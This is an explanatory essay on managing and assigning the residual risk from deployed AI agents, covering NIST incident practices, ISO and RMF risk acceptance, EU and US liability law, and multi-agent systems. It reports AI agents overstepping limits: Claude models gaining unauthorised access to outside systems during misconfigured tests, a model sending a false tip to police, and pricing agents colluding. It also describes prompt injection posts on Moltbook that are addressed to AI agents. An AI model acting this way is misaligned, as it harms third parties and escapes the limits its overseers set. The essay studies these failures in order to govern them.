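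The outcome also depended on a website that Anthropic doesn't control, where the tip was marked as spam and so never reached investigators. A more convincing message might have taken up several days of a detective's time.

### More serious incidents with one cause

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These cases are good evidence that separate safeguards can fail together. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, as is normal for such tests. But a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

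That mistake removed the barrier around the test and made the instructions false, so a model that believed them would have had less reason to hold back. The evaluation appeared to have two protections, the barrier and the model's own restraint, but both relied on the same assumption about the network. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, so the mistake was partly a failure to settle who was responsible for checking the connection.

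Anthropic's first search for these incidents scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which staff noticed in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation. That set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

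A great many of the 481 million runs probably gave Claude no opportunity to reach an outside system, so four in 481 million isn't a failure rate. A Claude model that reviews Claude's transcripts may also share some of Claude's blind spots, as two similar filters do. The October report has no better figure. As Rijo points out, it omits the number of incidents Anthropic found, the number of transcripts it reviewed and the share of runs affected.

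Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In nine of 43 runs (21%), Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general releases were off. This rate would be a poor estimate for an agent that does routine purchasing, because it comes from one model in a hacking exercise with few restraints.

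### Ten practices for when controls fail

The US government published guidance for such failures the same month. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

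The guidance arranges the practices in five stages. Sorting them by the kind of work they involve, and applying them to the false tip, gives this:

| Stage | Practice | Main kind of work | For the false tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Technical | Restrict the sites and forms that the model can use |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational and staff readiness | Organisational | Decide how serious a false report is and who responds |
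| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Technical | Flag the submission on 18 July |
| Detect | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Technical | Test whether the monitor notices sensitive forms |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | Both | Keep the transcript and work out what happened |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Technical | Stop the test |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before resuming | Both | Test the new blocks and decide whether to restore web access |
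| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Organisational | Tell the police |
| Report | 9. Notifying government | Organisational | Tell the relevant agencies |
| Report | 10. Sharing information publicly | Organisational | Publish an account |

Four practices are mainly technical, four are mainly organisational and two need both. The division is rough. Practice 1, for example, includes narrow permissions, a monitored gateway for network access and a way to terminate an agent quickly, but it also calls for a policy on how to respond to defined scenarios and instructions that clearly state the limits of a task. The Philadelphia test lacked such instructions.

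Practice 1 also tells organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. This change of assumption is useful because a company that expects its agent to exploit gaps in its controls has more reason to limit what the agent could reach through them, and to plan its response for when the agent does so.

Practice 2 includes drills, severity scores and a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel can catch problems that internal monitoring misses. According to Rijo, the operator of one web service that Claude had used contacted Anthropic. The channel would have been little help with the tip to the police, who didn't know that an AI model had sent it.

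The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Its examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions. The false tip might qualify, because the operator presumably never wanted the model to invent evidence, though someone would have to judge whether it was significant. An attack through a forged supplier email would not normally qualify, because the definition treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. The manufacturer would have to handle that attack as an ordinary security incident, so it needs a plan for both kinds of incident.

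Responsibilities between companies are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists clearer coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. If the manufacturer's agent sent false reports to a supplier's bank, the two firms behind the agent might each expect the other to report the problem.

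### The evidence and the three views

These results considerably strengthen the case for relying on technical controls. TS-Guard and TS-Flow cut the share of attacks that succeed from about 70% to about 5%, a larger measured effect than anyone has shown for a governance framework. Limiting permissions can reduce the loss further, even when nobody knows how often the filters fail. But at 5%, 50 of every 1,000 attacks would still succeed, and the false tip got through a gap in the instructions that would have remained even if they had been enforced perfectly. A company that relied on controls alone would also need someone to look for failures and tell the people affected.

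Those gaps are a reason to put governance first. People had to decide which tests to monitor, who would check a partner's network settings and when to call the police, and each decision affected how much harm was possible or how long it went unnoticed. But Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it publishes regular risk reports, and the incidents still happened. More policy of the same kind might not have helped, whereas blocking the form or taking the test offline would have stopped the tip regardless of policy.

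The layered view fits the evidence best, because the two kinds of measure address different parts of the same failure. The ten practices take this approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* does too, proposing that companies document technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents before they continue a training run. But the four cybersecurity incidents show that several layers can fail together. Anthropic and its partner had a barrier, a set of instructions and two organisations that could have checked the connection, and one misunderstanding undermined them all.

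## Who should accept residual risk inside an organisation

Filters and spending caps can reduce the risk from the manufacturer's purchasing agent, but a person still has to decide whether to run it with the risk that remains. When a policy engine allows a $9,000 order, it applies a limit that a person set earlier, and that person accepted the risk by setting it.

Whoever accepts a risk needs authority over the money or activity at stake and enough knowledge to understand what could go wrong. They also need to be accountable, which means having to explain the decision later and facing some consequence if it was careless. A policy engine can't be held accountable in this way because nobody can discipline it, even if the company gives it a kind of authority by letting it raise its own limits, and even if it has better data on past orders than anyone on the staff. If it accepted a risk and the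 company lost money, the managers would have to ask who had let it do so.

### Four candidates

The engineers who built the agent know the most about it, including which tests they skipped and whether the filter reads attachments. A manager with a one-page summary may not see why these details matter. But if the engineers accepted the residual risk, they would be judging their own work, often under pressure to launch, and accepting losses that would come out of someone else's budget.

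The business unit that benefits from an agent has good reason to weigh its gains against its risks. The head of procurement, for example, gains if the agent saves money and loses if it pays a fraudster. The main objection to having the unit accept the risk is that some of the harm falls on others. A leaked contract could hurt the sales department or a supplier. A manager with a quarterly savings target may also discount a rare loss that will probably come after they have changed jobs.

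A central AI governance team, like the one ARC expects to run its process, can hold every department to the same standard and notice when several agents depend on the same untested filter. But it gets none of the benefit from an agent and much of the blame for a failure, so its safest course is to delay or refuse approval. It may also have too much to review. *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, by the consultancy BCG, describes companies that went from a handful of models to hundreds of systems and tools, with low-risk requests taking attention away from high-risk ones. BCG sells advice on such problems, but a simple estimate also suggests a heavy workload. If a company had 300 agents and spent two days reviewing each one twice a year, the reviews would take 1,200 working days a year, or more than five full-time staff.

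Only senior management or the board has enough authority to accept a loss that could threaten the company. In guidance on its AI framework, which myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-2.3* reproduces, NIST expects senior leaders to affirm the organisation's appetite for AI risk and to be responsible for managing it. But directors know little about any single agent, so a board that had to approve all 300 would probably sign a list without assessing each one.

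The business unit seems the best default for accepting residual risk, provided there is a limit on how much it can accept. The board would set the risk appetite and decide how large a loss each manager may accept. The engineers would supply the evidence and vouch for its accuracy. The central team would check that evidence and could send a doubtful case to someone more senior, but one named person would still accept the risk in each case.

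### What existing rules require

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to approve both the treatment plan and the residual risks, according to Cyberday's *6.1.3*. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* also places management approval in this clause but mentions only how the organisation will manage significant risks, so a company working from that summary could miss the need to approve residual risks. The standard lets the organisation choose the managers, so the manufacturer could designate its head of procurement, its head of AI governance or its chief executive.

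US federal agencies have a more definite rule. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, a senior official called the authorising official decides whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. The official receives an executive summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports and a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. Under NIST's *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), the official may appoint a representative to do much of the work but can't delegate the final decision.

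The matching control in the federal catalogue, which CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces, covers low-impact as well as high-impact systems. The official must authorise the system before it starts operating and accept any controls the system inherits. If the purchasing agent relied on a company-wide gateway, for example, the official would have to accept that dependence, and a senior official would have to authorise the gateway.

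NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) lists the authorising official separately from the business owner and from the person or group that oversees risk across the organisation. This separation makes an organisation less likely to accept a project's risk out of enthusiasm for the project. It suits agencies with many senior officials, but a ten-person firm could not fill all of these roles.

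The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for public bodies, says that, ideally, the departmental board signs off the appetite for AI risk and an identifiable AI governance officer leads the team that manages the risks. Accepting a risk is appropriate only when it falls within the organisation's tolerance. The toolkit acknowledges that defining the appetite is the hardest part, and without clear levels, a manager can't tell which risks they may accept.

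### Adding up what managers have accepted

Managers can each accept a reasonable risk and together accept more than the company wants. If 30 managers each accept an expected loss of $10,000 a year from an agent, all within their own limits, the company has accepted an expected loss of $300,000 a year. That total is the same whether or not the failures are connected, but if all 30 agents run on the same model, one new attack could work on all of them, making the losses much more likely to occur in the same week.

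*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), NIST's draft of Special Publication 800-221 Revision 1, explains how organisations can use registers of technology risks as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft covers AI along with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. It would have organisations express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. NIST released the draft on 22 October and is taking comments until 7 December.

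In the edition that the draft revises, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2023) list common shortcomings, including a lack of standard measures and too much focus on single systems. If procurement records its risks in dollars and customer service scores them from 1 to 5, someone has to convert the figures before adding them. The UK toolkit makes this easier by attaching probabilities to its likelihood scores, so that a 3, for example, means a 20% to 50% chance.

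A combined register would show senior managers the $300,000 and the shared model. They could then accept the total, lower some limits or move half the agents to a different model. None of the 30 managers could have made that choice, because each saw only one agent.

### Singapore's allocation

IMDA warns in its framework for agents that some risk will always remain, and tells organisations to decide whether that risk is tolerable and acceptable. It doesn't specify who should make this decision. In its example of divided responsibilities, leaders set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalating problems. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, cybersecurity teams set baseline guardrails and look for weaknesses, and users follow the policies and report faults.

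Accepting residual risk would fit best with the leaders, since they decide which uses to permit. But IMDA doesn't list it among their responsibilities, so a company could copy the whole example and still have nobody formally accept that risk. For accountability, IMDA also recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If it is tied to a supervising agent, someone still has to answer for that agent.

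Among parties outside the organisation, IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform providers, tool providers and the firms that build complete systems. The deployer remains accountable for what its agents do, but should use contracts to settle obligations on security, performance and data protection. If a contract leaves a gap, the deployer should reconsider whether the agent is still within its risk tolerance. For instance, if the manufacturer's supplier won't provide logs of the agent's tool calls, the head of procurement can find another way to log them, narrow the agent's job or knowingly accept a larger risk.

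### A detailed allocation in AAGATE

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source platform for controlling agents, built around the four functions of NIST's AI framework. Its tables divide 40 activities among ten roles. For each activity, a role is responsible (it does the work), accountable (it answers for the result), consulted or informed. People hold nine of the roles. The tenth is the Governing-Orchestrator Agent (GOA), software that receives alerts about other agents and can cut off their network access within milliseconds.

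These six activities show the strengths and weaknesses of the scheme:

| Activity | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a risk or fix the problem | Security; governance, risk and compliance | Executive |
| Set the thresholds for human approval and the kill switch | GOA | Executive |
| Quarantine an agent | Reliability engineers | GOA |
| Trigger the kill switch | GOA; reliability engineers | Nobody |
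| Hunt for threats | Red team | GOA; reliability engineers |
| Update permitted tools and rules after an incident | Security | Nobody |

The first row is mostly workable. Specialists prepare the decision and an executive answers for it, much as in the federal process. But the product owner, who probably understands the benefits best, is only consulted. An executive at a company with hundreds of agents would also need to delegate the smaller decisions, which the tables don't cover.

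Making the GOA accountable for quarantine doesn't work. If it wrongly cut off the purchasing agent and stopped a production line, the plant manager would want an explanation from a person who could change the rules. There is good reason to let software carry out a quarantine, because it acts quickly, but the head of security could still answer for the rules it follows. The second row has a similar weakness, because the software sets the thresholds for its own kill switch. The executive who answers for those thresholds would need independent advice on whether they are too lax.

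The gaps in the last column may be oversights, and a company could fill them in a few minutes. The gaps matter most for the kill switch, since engineers may hesitate to stop a profitable agent if they don't know who will back them. Threat hunting has two accountable parties, and each could assume the other is in charge.

### A record of one decision

Suppose the manufacturer also sells spare parts online and wants an agent to issue refunds. Its risk-acceptance record, with invented figures, might look like this:

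| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The agent may issue refunds for spare parts |
| Owner | Head of customer service, who may accept an expected loss of $15,000 a year and up to $20,000 from one incident |
| Limits | $100 per refund and $2,000 a day in total, paid only to the card that the customer used |
| Evidence | In a test on 2,000 past requests, the agent paid 20 that it should have refused and refused 30 that it should have paid |
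| Remaining risk from errors | 20,000 requests a year × 1% × $40 average refund = $8,000 a year |
| Remaining risk from fraud | 10% chance each year × $14,000, the most an attacker could take before the weekly check = $1,400 a year |
| Harm to customers | About 300 wrong refusals a year, each with the right to a review by a person |
| Known gap | Nobody has tested hidden instructions in customers' photos of damaged parts |
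| Valid | 1 February to 31 July 2027; after that, the agent may only draft refunds |
| Events that force a new decision | A change of model, tool, instructions or limits; a successful attack; more than 2,500 requests in a month; six or more wrong payments in a monthly sample of 200 decisions |

The expected loss is $8,000 + $1,400 = $9,400 a year, which is within the owner's authority. Both parts are uncertain. Twenty errors in 2,000 requests are consistent with a true error rate of about 1.5%, which would raise the cost of errors to $12,000. The 10% chance of fraud is a guess, but it would have to exceed 50% before the total passed $15,000, or about 21% if the error rate were 1.5%. The owner can therefore make a reasonable decision without knowing the exact chance of fraud.

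The owner's second limit is necessary because actual fraud losses could be much larger than the expected $1,400. The company will lose nothing in most years, but it could lose $14,000 in a bad one. The 300 wrong refusals need their own row because they don't appear in the dollar total, and most of the harm they cause falls on customers who had no part in the decision.

The monthly sample is a fairly weak way to detect a rise in errors. If the agent still pays 1% of requests wrongly, the sample will contain six or more errors by chance in only about one month in 60. If the rate triples to 3%, it will contain that many in a little over half of months, so the company might take two or three months to notice. A larger sample would detect the rise sooner but would take more staff time.

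### When to decide again

The figures in the record apply to one combination of model, tools and permissions. If the supplier replaces the model, the 1% error rate is evidence about a system the company no longer uses. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but still accept a kind of forged receipt that the old one rejected.

A new tool can make an existing limit ineffective. If the agent is given a tool to edit customers' card details, the rule that refunds go only to the card on file will no longer stop a thief. A change in permissions can alter the potential loss even if the agent behaves as before. Raising the daily cap from $2,000 to $10,000 would increase the most an attacker could take in a week from $14,000 to $70,000. That is well above the $20,000 that the head of customer service may accept, so someone more senior would have to decide.

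Models and instructions change so often that a full review each time may be impractical. IMDA suggests matching the review to the change. Refining a prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions could require an immediate new risk assessment. IMDA also suggests a review when the business, the agent's performance or the law changes. This approach is sensible, but even a small prompt edit can matter a great deal, such as one that deletes an instruction never to refund the same order twice.

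Automatic tests would reduce the work of making frequent decisions. After each change, the company could rerun the 2,000 past requests, and the owner could confirm the existing decision in a few minutes if the results were similar and the limits were the same. This works only if the company knows about the change, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model. The expiry date provides for changes that nobody noticed.

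Huang and colleagues would have a decentralised autonomous organisation decide on changes to an agent's risk or permissions. Such a body usually decides by a vote of its members and records the decisions on a blockchain. The record would be hard to alter, but a vote spreads accountability across everyone who took part. A named owner would be easier to question if the decision turned out badly.

### Approvers who can't check

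Many companies handle residual risk by having a person approve each action an AI agent proposes. Suppose a purchasing agent proposes 400 orders a day and a proper check takes five minutes. One reviewer working eight hours can check 96 of them. To get through all 400, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each and will have to approve most on trust. The reviewer will still be logged as the approver of any fraudulent order that gets through.

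Blaming the reviewer would be unfair and would hide the cause. The reviewer had formal authority to refuse the order but did not have time to find out whether they should. The manager who gave one person 400 approvals a day effectively accepted the risk that most orders would go unchecked, and the acceptance record should name that manager as the risk's owner.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very fast responses may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own because reviewers also have little to reject when the agent makes few errors. If 1% of the 400 daily orders are wrong, a perfect reviewer will reject only four. The company could learn more by adding a few orders it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches.

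Better information also helps. In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language before asking for approval. It can also ask again about a command the user already approved if a new version looks suspicious. But an explanation helps only if it is accurate, and IMDA cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately describe its actions. The purchasing agent's reviewer should therefore see the supplier's original quote and bank details, not just the agent's summary of them.

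The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Checking each day's 400 orders properly would take more than 33 hours of work, so the company would need at least five full-time reviewers. If the head of procurement won't pay for them, the company could require approval only for orders above $2,000. With 60 such orders a day, one reviewer could check them in five hours. The other 340 would go through without review, and the head of procurement would have to accept that risk in writing.

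## Who should bear residual risk outside the deploying organisation

The head of procurement can also accept a risk that will never cause the manufacturer a loss. Accepting a risk means going ahead despite it, while bearing a risk means suffering the loss if things go wrong. Inside a company, a manager who accepts a risk usually answers to the people whose money would be lost. When the loss falls on an outsider who had no say, the manager may not answer to that person at all.

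Suppose the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent report suspected invoice fraud to a credit bureau. The agent misreads a small supplier's invoice and reports the supplier, and the supplier's bank freezes its credit. The supplier can't buy materials and loses $200,000 before anyone corrects the record. If the chance of such an error is 5% a year, the supplier's expected loss is 0.05 × $200,000, or $10,000 a year. The manufacturer could truthfully record its own expected loss as zero if the supplier has no successful legal claim.

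### One loss and four principles

Two companies could make the error less likely. The developer could have the agent check each report against the original invoice. That would cost $100,000 a year to maintain, or $200 for each of its 500 customers, and would prevent 60% of the errors. The manufacturer could pay a member of staff $3,000 a year to review every report, which would prevent 80%. If the two measures work independently, using both leaves 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the original risk:

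| Measures | Cost a year | Supplier's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Developer's check | $200 | $4,000 | $4,200 |
| Manufacturer's review | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Both | $3,200 | $800 | $4,000 |

One principle, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is that whoever can reduce a risk most cheaply should pay when it causes harm. If the supplier bears the loss, neither the manufacturer nor the developer has a financial reason to reduce the risk, and the total stays at $10,000. If the manufacturer has to pay, it will introduce the review, and the total falls to $5,000. It would also pay $200 towards the developer's check, but it can't commission a $100,000 feature alone. If the developer has to pay, it will build the check, and the total falls to $4,200, but the manufacturer then has no financial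 reason to introduce the review.

Moving the loss from the supplier to either company therefore saves at least $5,000 a year, and picking the better of the two saves only $800 more. A legislature that can't tell whether developers or deployers are better placed to prevent a harm could still get most of the saving by choosing either. Making both act is harder to justify, because once the developer's check exists, the review costs $3,000 and prevents only $3,200 of loss. The review would stop being worthwhile if the reviewer tended to miss the same errors as the check.

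All of this assumes that victims find out what happened and win their claims. If only one injured supplier in three recovered its loss, the review would save the manufacturer about $2,700 a year in compensation and cost $3,000, so a company that considered only its own money would skip it.

Deployers and developers can do different things to reduce risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, says in an issue brief that deployers can use established security measures such as sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring and audit logs. Developers still have work to do against prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory. This description is fair, although developers benefit if others hold deployers responsible for preventing these failures.

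A second principle assigns the loss to whoever controls the agent. Under this principle, the manufacturer should pay because it gave the agent access to the credit bureau and could revoke that access at any time. This is much easier for a court to apply because it doesn't have to estimate what each safeguard would have cost. It works less well when the developer hosts the agent and can quickly replace its model, because the two companies then share control and the manufacturer may not know the model has changed.

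Others would divide the loss in proportion to what each company gains from the agent. If the agent is worth $54,000 a year to the manufacturer and earns the developer a profit of $6,000, the manufacturer would pay $180,000 of the supplier's loss and the developer $20,000. Many people will find this fair, since the two companies gain by exposing somebody else to a risk. But profits are hard to measure and easy to move between subsidiaries, and a start-up that loses money on every customer would owe nothing.

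The last candidate is whoever can best insure the loss, which seems to be the developer because it can spread the cost over 500 customers. If each customer has a 5% chance of such an incident each year, the developer should expect about 25 a year, costing $5 million in total, which it could cover by adding $10,000 to each customer's annual price. But if a faulty update led every customer's agent to make a false report in the same week, the losses would total $100 million. The supplier could insure itself against a sudden loss of credit, but then the victim would be paying the premium for a risk that other people chose.

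In this case, the manufacturer should probably compensate the supplier first, then recover a share from the developer if the developer's product was at fault. The supplier knows who its customer is but has no good way to discover which model the agent uses or why the model misread the invoice. The manufacturer may recover little from the developer, however, because software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a manufacturer that pays $12,000 a year for the agent would recover at most $12,000 of the $200,000. The supplier should also be able to claim directly from the developer, in case the manufacturer has gone out of business.

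### When agents from several organisations interact

The false report involved one agent, so everybody knows which agent made the error. It is harder to tell when agents deal with each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examine this problem for the Australian government in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (10 August 2026). They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents have in common, and for each failure they ask who is in a position to act.

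In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a contractor asks a company's general assistant for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The assistant passes the request on in ordinary prose to a booking agent. The request doesn't mention a departure airport or a class of travel, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Neither agent has obviously malfunctioned, and the request passed between them was accurate but incomplete.

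The main remedy is a structured handoff, in which the assistant fills in a form with fixed fields and, if the airport field is empty, the booking agent stops and asks. The company could also check the final booking against the original request, and log what each agent inferred as well as what it received. The company pays for the ticket and can take all these steps itself, so the loss falls on the party that can prevent it. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from this kind of miscoordination, so it is worth preventing even though legal rules would add little.

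Companies may wrongly assume they are in this tier. The manufacturer governs its purchasing agent, but if a supplier starts using its own agent to answer the purchasing agent's emails, the system includes a part the manufacturer doesn't control.

In the second tier, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as on an online marketplace. The example is price collusion. Several large sellers tell their pricing agents to maximise profit, and the marketplace forbids collusion. Each agent learns from experience that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level without the agents exchanging messages. Older software may already have had a similar effect. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted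 algorithmic pricing.

Each seller could monitor its agent's reasoning for signs of coordination, but sellers profit from collusion, so they have little reason to look. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace's agreement to require sellers to do this monitoring and share the results. The marketplace can also watch for prices that rise together and suspend the agents involved.

Customers bear the cost and can't apply any of these controls. Suppose five sellers each sell 100,000 items a year at $2 above the competitive price. Customers overpay by $1 million in total, but a person who buys three items loses $6 and isn't going to sue. If sellers only had to compensate victims who made claims, they would keep nearly all of the money. A regulator's fine or a collective action is a more realistic way to make companies bear the cost of harms like this.

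The third tier is the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents and the sensible default is distrust. A company's agent can end up there by accident, for example when a customer-service agent follows a customer's link and connects to an outside service. The company can prevent much of this by limiting the agent to an approved list of services and testing whether outsiders can get it to connect to others.

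Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 prompt injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Sixty were duplicate posts from one account, with instructions addressed to any AI agent reading them. Some such instructions tell the agent to pass the attack on, so they could reach companies that have never used Moltbook. Reid and colleagues discuss the case under shared rules, but a company with no connection to the platform has no agreement to rely on and is effectively in the third tier.

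Such a company can still protect itself by stripping hidden text from web pages and having a separate agent, with no power to act, paraphrase whatever remains. But it can't make the platform secure. Moltbook reportedly allowed anyone to edit existing posts, so a post that was harmless when checked could later become an attack. Tracing an infection back through several companies requires each of them to label where its data came from. Without those labels, the victim may never find anyone to sue.

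Reid and colleagues place ungoverned risks mainly in this tier, in counterparties whose identity no one can verify and in the collective behaviour of large populations of agents. Their examples are populations that copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure or acquire abilities that no individual agent has and nobody approved. In such cases, each deployer could have acted reasonably, and there might be no single faulty decision for a court to find.

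They also describe gaps that affect even a company that governs all of its own agents. Nobody has adequate methods for testing a whole system of interacting agents. Keeping models' reasoning readable to humans depends on many vendors and developers, each of which may find it more efficient to let the reasoning become less readable. Existing databases of AI incidents rely mostly on public reports, and nobody collects the subtle failures that companies find internally and don't disclose. The missing data affects compensation as well as prevention, because insurers can't price the risk of failures they don't know about.

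### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act has an explicit test for residual risk. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the foreseeable risks and reduce them, first through design as far as technically feasible, then through other measures and information for deployers. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement or to whom the risk must be acceptable, and it gives the people exposed to the risk no role in the decision. Since the duty is the provider's, the provider judges first, and a regulator may later disagree.

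Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Deployers have fewer duties. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. If the manufacturer turned its purchasing agent into a tool for ranking job applicants, it would probably become the provider and have to make the Article 9 judgement itself.

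Because of the postponement Dhiman describes, these duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Breaches can lead to fines, but these go to public authorities, and the Act has no scheme for compensating the person harmed. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability to make compensation claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap, and much sooner. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect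 or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

Suppose an agent that manages a home's heating disables a safety limit and a resident suffers burns. The resident could claim against the maker without showing negligence. The small supplier in the invoice case could not, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim under the directive. Its lost credit also falls outside the damage covered, which is limited to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of private data. The supplier would have to rely on national law, perhaps on a claim for negligence or defamation.

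California has taken a narrower step with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. If an AI system is alleged to have caused harm, defendants that developed, modified or used it can't argue in their defence that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. In a Californian court, the manufacturer therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent decided by itself to send the report, but the supplier would still have to prove the rest of its claim.

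AB 316 names developers and users together but doesn't divide the loss between them. That seems reasonable for a short statute, because it rules out the one argument under which nobody would pay and leaves the division to contracts and courts.

### Should following a framework reduce liability?

Colorado was the main American experiment in giving companies legal credit for following AI governance frameworks. Its 2024 AI statute, SB 24-205, dealt with discrimination by systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. A company accused of a violation had a defence if it had found and fixed the problem through testing, feedback or internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. As Dhiman notes, Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so the defence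 would have helped a company only against the state. The statute gave victims no claim of their own.

Supporters of such credit reasonably argue that some companies won't adopt a framework without a reward, because it costs money now and the losses it prevents may never happen. With a known standard, a small company can also learn in advance what counts as reasonable care, which it might otherwise learn from a judge years later. Colorado's version had the further merit of rewarding companies that looked for problems. Without some protection, a company may prefer not to test its agent, because a written record of a known defect would be damaging in court.

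Ohio's data security law is a precedent. Since 2018, it has given companies a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Unlike Colorado's defence, companies can use it against claims brought by the victims themselves.

The objection is that a defence leaves the loss with whoever suffered it. If the manufacturer held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and this were a complete defence, the supplier would still have lost $200,000 and would have nobody to claim it from. The manufacturer would also lose its financial reason to pay $3,000 for a person to review reports, since it would owe nothing either way. Yet the certificate provides little evidence of whether this agent misreads invoices.

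NIST's framework is an even odder basis for a defence. Organisations choose which of its outcomes to pursue, so two companies could both claim to follow it while doing very different things. A court would need a test of compliance, which NIST has not written. NIST is also revising the framework, and the revision could change what the defence requires for political reasons unrelated to safety.

American courts have long dealt with a similar question. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a storm sank barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the tugs' owners liable, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. It treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof.

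That is a good model for AI frameworks. Following a framework should count as evidence that a company was careful, especially if the company can show that it led to a control against the kind of failure that occurred. It could also justify a smaller fine or protect against punitive damages, which exist to punish bad conduct. But it shouldn't reduce what an injured outsider receives where the law would otherwise require compensation. The company would still have most of the incentive to adopt the framework, and the supplier wouldn't pay for it.

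Failing to follow a framework can also count against an organisation. Dhiman observes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline. If that continues, ignoring it may look careless to a court even where no statute mentions it. Similarly, under the European directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question, but meeting the requirement doesn't prove that the product was safe.

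### What insurance can pay for

A company may owe more than it has, a problem that insurance could solve but liability law can't. If the manufacturer or the developer goes bankrupt, a $200,000 judgement is worth little to the supplier unless an insurer covers it.

An insurer also has a reason to ask about controls before it sells a policy. AIUC links its cover to its AIUC-1 certificates for agents. This is a good arrangement in principle, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent will pay claims on it, whereas an ordinary certifier mainly risks its reputation. But a vendor's policy protects the vendor. If the manufacturer gave a certified agent bad permissions and a court held only the manufacturer liable, that policy would pay the supplier nothing. The manufacturer should therefore ask who holds the policy, what events it covers and whether the cover depends on settings that the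 manufacturer controls.

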